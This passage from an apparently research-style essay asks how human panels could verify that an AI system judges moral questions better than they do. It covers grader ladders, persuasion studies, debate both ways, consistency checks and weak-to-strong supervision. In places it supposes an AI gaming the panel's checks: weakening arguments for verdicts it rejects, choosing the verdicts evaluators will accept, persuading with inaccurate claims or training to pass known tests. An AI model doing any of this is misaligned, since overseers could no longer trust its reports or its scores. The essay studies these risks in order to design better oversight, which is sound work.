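The graders are supposed to judge how well a candidate reasons, not whether they like its conclusions. They may make exceptions for conclusions, such as that the Earth is flat, that are so wrong that something must have gone badly wrong in reaching them. Developers could also build several systems and trust them where they agree. The essay's main support for the second step is that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level.

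Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, by this plan or another, such as choosing reasoning methods by their record in checkable fields. Bentham's Bulldog also raises two doubts about the ladder. The first is that graders might eventually reach a level at which they could no longer recognise work better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog would find this a bit surprising, since the pattern of recognising better work seems to hold in philosophy and elsewhere. The second is that skill may not lead to truth. The ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case ladders could lead in different directions and never converge. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already have substantive philosophical knowledge that formal skill alone can't explain,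 and that whatever gave it to us may also work for AI.

*MoReBench* illustrates the second doubt. It gave almost equal marks to good analyses on opposite sides of the same dilemma, as its designers intended. A ladder built on such marks could produce excellent advocates for both sides of the dispute about the nurse. To choose between them, the graders would have to decide which side was right, and the ladder would no longer be neutral.

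One commenter on the essay found it "not at all obvious" that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they do it. Parfit is a doubtful example, because most people who admire his work knew his reputation before they read it. It is also unclear whether a reader who picked him out unaided would have recognised his rigour or the truth of his conclusions. The commenter argued that progress on unverifiable questions generally comes from contact with the world and not from thought alone. If so, a ladder made only of graders and essays would leave out much of what has improved people's moral views.

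The plan may work particularly badly for ethics. *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, concedes that philosophy, and ethics most of all, may be even harder to evaluate than other conceptual research.

### How small errors build up

Occasional grading errors wouldn't stop successive generations from improving on average. If each generation had a 90% chance of being one step better than the last and a 10% chance of being one step worse, the average gain after ten generations would be eight steps.

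Mistaken standards do more damage, because each generation can pass them on to the next. Suppose perfect graders would raise skill by one unit per generation. The real graders also reward something else, such as a confident tone, so their marks correlate with true quality at 0.9 and the first gain is only 0.9 units. The next generation learns what good reasoning is from those marks, and its own marks correlate with them at 0.9. If its new errors are unrelated to the old ones, its marks correlate with true quality at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. By the tenth generation, the correlation falls to 0.35.

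The gains over ten generations then add up to 5.9 units instead of ten. More generations would help less and less, since the total can never exceed

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 units.

A limit of nine units might still be a great achievement. But with a correlation of 0.7 the limit is only 2.3 units, and the ladder gets nearly that far within ten generations. The graders would see no sign of a problem, because each generation's own graders would score it a full unit better than the last.

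The correlation could also rise. If better reasoners are better graders, each generation would correct some of the errors it inherited. Whether the correlation rises or falls probably depends on how good the first standards were. Nguyen's runaway echo chambers have the same structure, except that here the judge trains its advisers as well as choosing them.

The original philosophers could slow the drift by grading a sample of work from every generation. They would catch recognisable departures from their standards, but couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar style of argument from the eighth generation was an advance or a bad habit. Comparing several separate ladders would help if the systems on them made different errors, but models that learned from much of the same text probably make similar ones.

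### Can weak performers recognise good work?

The best-known evidence comes from *Unskilled and unaware of it* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which reports four studies that tested people on humour, grammar and logic. People in the bottom quarter greatly overestimated how well they had done. On a logic test, they scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that these people did badly and didn't realise it because the skills they lacked were the same ones they needed to notice their mistakes.

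A follow-up to the grammar test bears more directly on the ladder. Several weeks later, the researchers invited back the top and bottom quarters and asked each person to grade five peers' tests. The poor performers graded less accurately. Oikofuge's blog summary, *Kruger Dunning unskilled and unaware of it*, reports that they also tended to keep their earlier opinion of themselves after reading other people's answers, while the top performers realised how well they had done and raised theirs. The poor performers had read better work without recognising that it was better, and a panel reading a superior candidate's reasons could make the same mistake.

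Critics have since argued that the effect is largely a statistical artefact. Some people score in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck on the day, so they seem to have overestimated themselves, an example of regression to the mean. Also, if nobody can estimate their own rank well and most people guess that they are above average, those at the bottom will be furthest from the truth. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, attribute the effect to the limits of the scale, since people near the bottom have little room to underestimate themselves. Defenders reply, as *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* notes, that the third and fourth of the original studies and later research are evidence that regression alone does not explain the effect.

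*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the dual-burden explanation on 151 students and graduates. Each person attempted 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then attempted 90 more and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Measuring skill on separate puzzles removed most of the regression to the mean. The less skilled people's confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right, but they made equally good use of the information they had and were less confident than the others. Their overestimation came overwhelmingly from the scores themselves, not from differences in insight.

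This dispute is about how people rate themselves and has little bearing on how they grade others. If luck had put some people in the wrong quarter, the two groups would have been more alike when they returned weeks later, which would have hidden a difference in grading skill rather than created one. McIntosh and colleagues also confirmed that less skilled people had less information for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the part of the original idea that matters most to a panel. Their lower confidence is more encouraging, because it suggests that a weak judge may have some sense of which disputes it is likely to get wrong.

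None of this refutes the claim that recognising good work is easier than producing it. The studies suggest that the two abilities rise and fall together, but a person's ability to recognise good work could still stay a little ahead. Grammar is also an unfavourable test of the claim, because recognising good grammar takes nearly the same knowledge as producing it. A better experiment would ask people to rank moral arguments, including some better than they could have written, and check whether they ranked the best ones highest. But researchers would first need to know which arguments were best, and they would have to rely on somebody's moral judgment to decide that.

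### What ratings of AI moral advice measure

Researchers have asked whether people *think* AI reasons better about morality. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked a representative sample of American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them which were which. The raters preferred GPT-4's on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When asked to guess the source, the raters did better than chance, perhaps partly because the AI's answers seemed better.

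In 2025, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger human opponent, *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column written by a philosopher. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu report in *Crocodile Tears* that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than the column's. The two models are now several generations old, so current systems might be rated higher still.

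However, a reader who rates advice as "correct" is probably comparing it with their own opinion. If the columnist has better moral judgement than most readers and sometimes reaches conclusions they dislike, a system that gave those readers a well-phrased version of their own views might get higher ratings because it agreed with them. The ratings may also reflect a single overall impression, since people who like an answer tend to call it thoughtful, trustworthy and correct.

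Raters also see only what the system writes, which may not reveal how it reached its verdict. Hubbard and colleagues gave four models from early 2025 a set of business dilemmas, running each model 15 times. In one, a chief executive can afford to improve either factory safety or environmental protection, but not both. The models rated choices like this one, between two values that people treat as sacred, much harder than choices between a sacred value and a commercial one (4.7 versus 2.3 on average). People tend to split about evenly when both values are sacred, but the models chose with more certainty, even though they called the choice difficult.

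The researchers see a worrying gap between what the models said and how they chose. That judgement may be too harsh, since a person can agonise over a decision and still be sure of it. Fifteen runs of one model are also more like one person answering 15 times than 15 people answering once. But a rater who read only the models' remarks about difficulty might well have credited them with doubts that had no effect on their choices.

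### Persuasion as a rival explanation

The panel in the position of Scott's student has better evidence than these raters, because it has changed its mind after considering arguments. But people also change their minds for bad reasons, and AI systems have become very good at persuading them.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the positions and were paid to research them. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of those who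 began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The AI seems to have won mainly by providing more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it made only about 12 and lost its advantage over the best group of debaters, who had by then practised against it.

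This can be a good way to change someone's mind, since people ought to revise their views when they learn relevant facts, and a candidate that knew more than the panel would have more to tell it. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People could also barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or invented things, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

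The panel may do better than these participants, who were ordinary members of the public answering questions about policy in online studies. The panel's members are ethicists who can take their time and look things up. Still, the result shows that people can feel they have learned something from a persuader without being able to tell whether it was true. Scott's student also feels that Scott has taught him something, and his ranking of Scott depends on that feeling being reliable.

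The experiment suggests two precautions. The panel could limit the length of the system's arguments, so that it isn't overwhelmed by the number of claims, and have someone check the factual claims. It could also judge the same dilemmas again months later without rereading the arguments. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the panel had come to understand something about the nurse's case, its new verdict should last longer than that effect did. But a lasting change might still be a mistake, and people can forget good arguments too.

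### Arguing both sides

A more direct test is to have the system argue for verdicts it rejects. Suppose the system and the panel disagree on 60 cases, the system argues its side in 40 of them, and the panel changes its mind in 30 of those. To tell whether the merits of the arguments or the system's skill at persuasion changed its mind, the panel needs to know how often the system can persuade people of verdicts it rejects.

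The panel can't find this out by listening to the opposite case itself, because it already held the verdict the system rejects. So it recruits a second panel of equally good ethicists who started out agreeing with the system in each of the 40 disputes. The system argues against its own verdicts to them, and the first panel counts how often they change their minds.

Suppose a system argues for one side in each of 40 moral disputes, and a panel changes its mind to agree in 30 of them, or 75%. A second panel hears the system argue for the opposite side in each dispute. If the second panel changes its mind to agree in 28 disputes, or 70%, the system can move people almost equally well in either direction. The five-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the first panel's changes of mind mainly show that the system is persuasive. If the second panel moves in only 8 disputes, or 20%,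 persuasive skill alone can't easily explain the result, because what the panels conclude depends heavily on which side the system argues for.

Some algebra shows how much each result could establish. Let *f* be the share of the 40 disputes in which the system's own verdict is right. Let *h* be the chance that it wins a panel over when it argues for a correct verdict, and *w* the chance when it argues for an incorrect one. If it argues equally well for both sides and the panels are equally easy to persuade, it should move

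- the first panel at a rate of *fh* + (1 − *f*)*w*;
- the second panel at a rate of (1 − *f*)*h* + *fw*.

These rates add up to *h* + *w* and differ by (2*f* − 1)(*h* − *w*).

When the panels move in 30 and 8 of the 40 disputes, the rates sum to 0.95 and differ by 0.55. If correct verdicts are easier to argue for, *h* is larger than *w*, and *h* − *w* can't exceed 0.95. So 2*f* − 1 must be at least 0.55 / 0.95, and *f* at least 0.79. Ignoring chance error, the system would be right in about 32 or more of the 40 disputes. Even if it were wrong in the other 20 disputes, it would still be slightly more accurate than the first panel over all 400 dilemmas.

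When the panels move in 30 of the 40 disputes if the system argues for its own view, and in 28 if it argues for the opposite, the rates differ by only 0.05, and *f* could lie anywhere from 0.55 to 1. A difference this small could easily arise by chance even if *f* were below one half. The system may be right about all 40 disputes, but its success in persuading the panels is no evidence of this, because it persuades them almost as well of the opposite view.

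The favourable result still depends on the assumption that *h* is larger than *w*. If the panels were more easily persuaded of incorrect verdicts than correct ones, the same figures of 30 and 8 would mean that *f* is 0.21 or less. The three-judge calculation had the same ambiguity. Resolving it for the panel would require the same kind of assumption, namely that ethicists who hear a good case for each side move towards the truth more often than away from it.

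The system may also have argued badly for the verdicts it rejected. If it moved people 75% of the time when it argued for its own verdict and 20% of the time otherwise, regardless of which verdict was right, the results would again be 30 and 8. A system might do this because its training discouraged it from defending verdicts it had judged wrong, or to get a high rating from the panel. It might also qualify its case so heavily that nobody could find it convincing.

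Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that all four models they tested were more persuasive when arguing for views they had said they held. The researchers asked the models for their views on 300 moral and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then argued both sides of each question in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the winner.

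But the models don't seem to have argued carelessly against their own views. Carro and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare each model's arguments for and against its own view. It rated the arguments against as clearer and more relevant, and they also tended to cite more evidence. The researchers suggest that defending something one doesn't believe may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds for AI.

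Another possible explanation for why debaters won more often when arguing for their own views is that the judge already shared those views. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it, so its own opinions probably had a large influence, and the debaters may have held many of the same opinions. The experiment used no human judges, so it can't show how a panel of ethicists would react. Debate experiments on questions with known answers address a different problem.

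To guard against weak advocacy, the panel could ask a different system that actually holds the rejected verdict to argue for it. It could also ask ethicists to remove badly argued cases from both sides, without telling them which system wrote each case. But the other system may be less capable overall, and the ethicists may judge an argument bad because they dislike its conclusion.

The panel should also check that the system actually holds the verdicts it defends as its own. When Carro and colleagues told models that the judge was the kind of person who would disagree with them, the models often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own. A system that knew something about the panel might similarly choose verdicts it expected to be able to defend to its members. It would then win more often with the verdicts it presented as its own than with the opposite ones, as a better moral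 judge should, but only because it had predicted what the panel would accept.

The system could also produce the favourable result without predicting anyone's reactions or arguing badly. Suppose some of the disputes are about farm animals, and both panels and the system care too little about the animals' suffering. Arguments that appeal to the farmers' interests will then persuade the first panel, while the opposite arguments will fail to persuade the second, however well the system makes them. The panels would be responding to a prejudice they share with the system, but under the control, their responses would count as evidence that the system was right.

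## Checks that do not use the disputed moral judgments

A panel could look for signs of a system's competence that it can check without settling the disputed moral questions, rather than weigh the system's arguments. Similarly, a juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good her eyesight is.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson can do something similar when two specialists contradict each other. He considers five sources of evidence:

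- the arguments the two experts give, and how each answers the other;
- whether further experts agree with one or the other;
- what qualified third parties think of them, including the credentials they have earned;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman's layperson has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them. The panel has many moral opinions, but for this test it has to set aside those about the 60 disputes. Some of the five sources are still more useful than others for finding the better moral judge, though a sceptic might say that this restriction makes them all useless.

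Goldman thinks experts' arguments can help even a layperson who can't assess them. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, though Goldman admits that practised debaters can give the same impression. Successful replies are very weak evidence when they come from a language model, which can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection. The panel also can't tell whether an answer rebuts the objection without judging the moral point itself.

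Agreement from further experts counts only if they would have noticed a mistake. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand of them add nothing to his word. In general, a second expert's support for a claim is extra evidence only if

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false).

If a second ethicist agrees with the first 80% of the time whether or not the first is right, her agreement is no evidence that the first is right. If she agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 45% of the time when the first is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that the first is right.

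Watson and Guidry-Grimes, in *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, write that their department of hospital ethicists includes a neo-Kantian, a pragmatist, a particularist (who thinks moral judgment depends more on the details of cases than on general principles) and someone who commits to no theory. Although they trained in very different places, they agree about the vast majority of their cases. This is better evidence than agreement among four students of one teacher. But they also work together and share their field's starting assumptions, such as that a patient able to decide may refuse treatment. If one of those assumptions were mistaken, all four would probably make the same mistake.

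Credentials are weaker evidence of competence than they seem. Goldman points out that examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the claims that the examiners consider fundamental. A credential in ethics is therefore evidence that its holder agrees with the examiners.

Evidence of bias transfers to ethics better than other kinds of evidence do. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A person needs no knowledge of pharmacology to see why this calls for caution. The panel can likewise find out who trained a system and what they sell. It can also give the system two versions of a case in which a company hid a fault from its customers, one naming the system's developer and the other a competitor, and compare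 the verdicts. If the system is harsher on the competitor, it is biased, whatever the right verdict is.

The panel shouldn't assume that a very able candidate will pass. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from psychological studies that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. A candidate with no stake in a case may still judge it badly. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the other experts they consult will have it too.

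Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources. He shows how a layperson can use them with the example of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only someone who knows astronomy can say whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must have some way of knowing that the rest of us lack. In the nurse's case, nobody will ever be able to observe that the lie was wrong, whatever the family later learns or feels. This makes morality look like one of Nguyen's cognitive islands.

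### Verdicts that can't all be right

The test with two company names is a consistency check. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed the method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for models whose answers nobody can verify. The tester asks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown, and looks for answers from the model that break the relation. For example, a forecaster that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gave less, the tester could know before the tournament began that at least one of the forecasts was wrong.

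The method works even when the candidate is far better than the tester. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). An amateur can see that if a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues compared the program's ratings before and after such changes on 200,000 positions. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search that targeted bad cases found up to nine times as many large errors as random sampling did.

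The team also tested language models that are now obsolete. One of them, GPT-3.5-turbo, made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects and for altered versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. This test is the closest to ethics, and it makes the moral assumption that a longer record shouldn't help a suspect. A panel testing a moral judge would need such assumptions too, but it could choose ones that neither side disputes.

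A panel can turn the results into a minimum number of errors. Suppose it writes each of its 400 dilemmas in two versions that differ only in wording, or in whether they mention the family's grief before or after the nurse's duty to be truthful. The system gives opposite verdicts on the two versions of 48 dilemmas, or 12%. Since both versions have the same correct verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong each time. At least 48 of the system's 800 verdicts are therefore wrong, or 6%. In general, if a share *i* of the pairs are inconsistent,

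error rate ≥ *i* / 2.

More versions can expose more errors. If the system calls the lie permissible in three of five versions and wrong in the other two, at least two verdicts are mistaken.

The calculation doesn't show whether the system was right on the 352 pairs where it was consistent. It could be right about all or none of them, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 6% to 94%. Suppose the panel takes the same test, with a long gap between the two versions, and reverses itself on 120 dilemmas, or 30%. Its accuracy is then between 15% and 85%. The system is clearly more consistent, but the ranges overlap so much that the panel can't conclude the system is more accurate.

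To rank the two, the panel has to assume something about the consistent pairs. Suppose each judge gets the same share, *c*, of its consistent pairs right. The system's accuracy is then 0.06 + 0.88*c* and the panel's is 0.15 + 0.70*c*, so the system is more accurate whenever *c* is above one half. If *c* is 0.9, the system is right 85% of the time and the panel 78%. But *c* may well differ between them. The system might be consistent because it applies a crude rule, such as "any lie is fine if it makes someone feel better", while the panel is less consistent because it sees what is wrong with that rule.

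Consistency tests can therefore refute a claim to competence but can't prove one. A judge who always gave the opposite verdict to a flawless judge would be wrong every time, yet would pass every rewording test that the flawless judge passes. The bail test would catch this judge, but only because its designers decided in advance which way the verdict should move.

A good result also means less if developers have trained the system to pass that test. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together, its rate of serious failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded ones. A panel would do well to keep some kinds of check secret from the developer.

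### A floor for moral competence

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, build a measure of moral competence from checks of this kind, without using expert answers. They call it a floor, because a system has to meet its conditions before it can reliably follow any moral outlook. There are four:

- *Verdict stability:* rewording a case should not change what the system does.
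- *Monotonicity:* as one morally relevant quantity grows, such as the harm from a chemical leak, the system may become more or less likely to act, but it should not go back and forth.
- *Decisiveness:* the system should not choose as if by tossing a coin.
- *Pareto viability:* if everyone involved prefers one option and those in authority permit it, the system should take it.

The researchers gave nine language models three cases in which they had to act or hold back. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak but has orders to wait for a legal review. In another, a support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a finance company's agent can tell a customer how the company uses her data or just send her a link to the policy. Each case had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and every model faced each of the 25 combinations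 100 times. Every model also faced each case 1,000 times with extra information that made one option clearly better.

If *p* is the share of runs in which a model acts, its decisiveness is 1 minus the average of 4*p*(1 − *p*) over the five levels of stakes. This is 1 for a model that always makes the same choice at a given level and 0 for one that splits evenly at every level. Apart from a correction for chance, monotonicity is the net change in *p* from the lowest stakes to the highest, divided by the total size of the changes between successive levels. A model whose rate of acting rose from 20% to 60% and then fell to 40% would score 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four condition scores, so a model that scores zero on any condition scores zero overall.

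No model met all four conditions in all three jobs, and average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. For eight of the nine models, changing only the wording shifted how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shift was as large as 99 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the customer's data. This shows the risk of trusting a system in one area because it does well in another, as Jed's friend trusts him.

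A panel also could not use the score to decide whether the agent should disclose the details about the customer's data, because the researchers wanted a measure that treats opposite policies alike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the details almost every time and scored 0.81. Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction to withhold them in 85–90% of runs and scored 0.80.

Libert and colleagues suggest that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that alignment can apply to. That seems too strong a conclusion from three scripted cases, especially since several models scored close to 1 in one of them. Both options in their dilemmas are also defensible, and a system that chooses differently on different days hasn't necessarily made a mistake if both options are permissible. The lower bound on errors applies only when the verdicts can't both be correct, such as "permissible" and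 "wrong".

A developer might also raise the stability score by having the system consider several wordings and act on the majority. This would make the system more predictable without making it any better at weighing moral considerations. Libert and colleagues warn that training for a high score could push models towards rigid rules, and they recommend using the measure only for evaluation.

### What happens to people who take the advice

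A panel could also look at what a candidate's advice leads to. This might give ethics something like a track record. The reasoning would go as follows:

1. Someone acts on an adviser's moral advice, and nothing else of importance changes in their life for a while.
2. Their life gets better or worse in ways that anyone with ordinary knowledge of people would connect with the advice.
3. A change for the better suggests that the advice was correct.
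4. If this happens in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation is that the adviser has moral knowledge.

Suppose a man hasn't spoken to his brother since a quarrel over their mother's will. An adviser tells him that he was in the wrong and should apologise. He does, and a year later the families are spending holidays together. Neighbours who could never have worked out who owed the apology can see that things went well. If the same adviser's advice keeps turning out this well, they have a reason to consult her.

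In a close-knit village, people may know enough about one another's lives to judge whether the advice made the difference. Elsewhere this would be hard to show, because people tend to ask for help when things are at their worst, and things often improve anyway. A hospital could address this problem by randomly assigning some nurses to follow the system's advice and the others to follow the panel's.

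But random assignment doesn't settle what counts as a change for the better. Defenders of this kind of test accept that calling a change positive takes some moral judgment, but say the judgment is elementary. Someone can know that a reconciled family is better off than a feuding one without being able to settle a dispute about a will. If the defenders are right, the test suits Nguyen's partial experts.

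Such a check works less well in the nurse's case. If the families who heard the comforting lie sleep better a year later than those who heard the truth, someone who thinks that lies are wrong only when they hurt people will count this in the system's favour. But the panel thinks the lie wrong even if the family never finds out, and it already expected the lie to comfort them. To treat the result as evidence against its verdict, the panel would first have to decide that comfort matters more than honesty here, which is the question in dispute.

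It also matters whose lives the panel examines. A record based on advisees alone would favor advisers who are good for their clients, whether or not their advice is right. A farmer's life may improve after an adviser tells him not to worry about his pigs, and Nguyen's man who learns to manipulate women might sincerely report that his life has never been better. An employee who reports a fraud may lose her job and still have done the right thing. A record of failure is more informative, since advice that regularly ends in misery the adviser didn't foresee counts against the adviser on most moral views.

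Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe the same difficulty in hospitals. They use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind learning environments, where feedback is quick and closely related to skill, and wicked ones, where it is missing or distorted. Surgeons work in a kind environment because they can usually tell whether they have fixed the problem, while clinical ethicists work in a wicked one because they have to advise on, among other things, what a medical decision should aim for.

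They don't think that this makes improvement impossible, but they say that feedback on an ethicist has to meet four conditions. It must

- come from people who are well placed to give it, and at the right time;
- avoid partiality and a biased selection of cases;
- be regular enough to capture a variety of cases;
- cover the full range of skills and knowledge that an ethicist should have.

Popular measures fail these conditions. Some ethics services now record how long patients stay in hospital, but an adviser who always favoured sending patients home would do well by that measure. Watson and Guidry-Grimes also distrust satisfaction reports and anecdotal praise, which a system trained to please its users could easily earn. They concede that the last condition is the hardest to meet, because checking whether any feedback tracks skill requires independent knowledge of what good advice is.

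### Borrowing a track record from another subject

If ethics can't supply a track record, perhaps a more checkable subject can. Bentham's Bulldog reports a plan of this kind by the researcher Carl Shulman:

1. Developers train several extremely capable AI systems to follow different rules of reasoning. The rules might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they prefer intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and how far they favour simple theories over ones that fit the data closely.
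2. The developers find out which system does best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They ask the winner about questions that nobody can check, including moral ones, and trust its answers.

Unlike the escalating ladder, this plan needs nobody to grade philosophical work.

According to Goldman, Philip Kitcher distinguishes two ways a scientist can decide how far to trust a colleague. In direct calibration, she compares the colleague's claims with her own opinions. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of other scientists whom she has already calibrated directly. The plan resembles indirect calibration, because the panel would establish the reliability of one judge, the winning system, and then use it to assess another. If the winner sided with the original system in 45 of the 60 disputes, the panel would have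 a reason to rank the original system above itself.

Kitcher's chain stays within one subject, as when a chemist relies on a second chemist's opinion of a third. Shulman's chain passes from chemistry to ethics, and Bentham's Bulldog considers an objection to this step. Good reasoning about checkable questions may mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, while good moral reasoning may also require starting from the right intuitions. Suppose two systems reason in the same way, but one starts from the intuition that deceiving people is wrong in itself and the other from the intuition that only suffering matters. They should predict eclipses and elections equally well. A mistaken moral intuition wouldn't lower either system's score, so the contest can't show which system has the right one, just as Roxanne's procedure couldn't reveal a stuck gauge.

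How much the plan achieves depends on how strongly skill on checkable questions correlates with moral accuracy. If developers train ten systems, the best of them on checkable questions will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on those questions. If the correlation is 0.5, that system should also be about 0.8 standard deviations above average in moral accuracy. If the correlation is zero, selecting that system should give no better moral accuracy than choosing one at random. Nobody can measure the correlation without already having a way to measure moral accuracy.

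Bentham's Bulldog replies that the training that produces such capable systems may also give them generally accurate intuitions. Many human intuitions go wrong because of biases. For example, we neglect the scale of a problem because we can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't have this weakness. A panel could test that by checking whether a system's concern grows with the number of victims. Other intuitions are harder to classify. Most parents care far more about their own child than about a stranger's. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a bias or one of the clearest moral truths, and somebody has to settle that before trying to remove it.

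The essay also suggests combining the views of several of the best systems, so that the peculiarities of any one do less damage, though this wouldn't remove mistaken intuitions that they share. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if a system with an excellent record elsewhere can't do good philosophy, it is hard to see how we could be sure that any system had done it well. That is a good reason to try the plan, but not an additional reason to believe the answers.

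### The parts of moral judgment that a panel can certify

The checks are most useful for eliminating candidates. Without taking a side on the nurse, a panel can reject a system that reverses itself when the wording changes, favours its developer or treats a worse criminal record as a reason to grant bail.

They can also show that a candidate is better than the panel at parts of the task. Jones and Schroeter (2012), in *Moral expertise*, argue that philosophers have concentrated too much on overall verdicts about what is right, and that moral expertise usually has several strands and covers a limited domain. The nurse's case has at least four:

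| Part of the judgment | Question in the nurse's case | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Will the family probably find out? | What happened in similar cases |
| Logic | Does the system apply its principle in the same way to the carer who lied to the man with dementia? | Comparing its verdicts and reasons |
| Freedom from known biases | Does the verdict depend on wording, order or whose hospital it is? | Changing one of these at a time |
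| Weighing | Does sparing the family justify deceiving them? | None |

The first three can matter a great deal. Watson and Guidry-Grimes say that many cases of ethical uncertainty in hospitals come from uncertainty about the facts, such as whether a patient is in pain, can make decisions or still agrees with an old directive. A system that was better than the panel at answering these questions could reach better verdicts in many cases without having better values.

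In favourable circumstances, this could support a conclusion about overall accuracy. Suppose the panel examines its 60 disputes with the system and finds that 25 rest on a factual question it can settle. The system had the facts right in 20 of these and the panel in five, and the panel accepts that the verdict should follow the facts each time. The other 35 disputes are about weighing. If the system is right in more than 10 of those, it is right in more than half of the 60 and is therefore more accurate than the panel.

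The system is therefore more accurate than the panel overall unless it is wrong in 25 or more of the 35 disputes about weighing. If the two were equally good at weighing, the system would be right in about half of the 35 and would lead by nearly four percentage points over all 400 dilemmas. The panel can conclude that the system is more accurate overall without settling any of the 35 disputes, provided it believes that the system isn't much worse than the panel at weighing. This is a weaker assumption than that the system is better at weighing.

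The panel would still need a reason for that belief, and the 25 factual disputes don't provide one. A system could know more than any farmer about how pigs feel pain and still give their pain too little weight. Its knowledge would make its advice about farm animals harder to fault, and people might defer to its judgment about that weight more than its record justifies.

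## Weak-to-strong supervision and the limits of the parallel

Even if the panel can't check how well a system weighs honesty against kindness, it might still be able to train a system that weighs them better than the panel does. Machine-learning researchers have repeatedly trained large models on the error-ridden answers of small ones, and the large models became more accurate than the small ones. These experiments are the best evidence that poor supervision can produce a superior judge, but whether the supervisor could tell that it had done so is a separate question.

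### A small model teaches a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such systems to test, so they let a small language model stand in for the people and a large one for the superhuman system. The team, at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. For a typical task they did the following:

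1. They trained a small model on half of the questions, using the correct answers.
2. They had this model, the weak supervisor, label the other half, where it made mistakes.
3. They trained a large model, the strong student, on those labels alone.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Its score is the ceiling.
5. They tested all three models on new questions with known answers.

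Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

The PGR is 0 if a student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which identified 56.6% of pictures correctly. A newer model identified 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after learning from correct ones. The PGR is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.415.

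The main results varied greatly by task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
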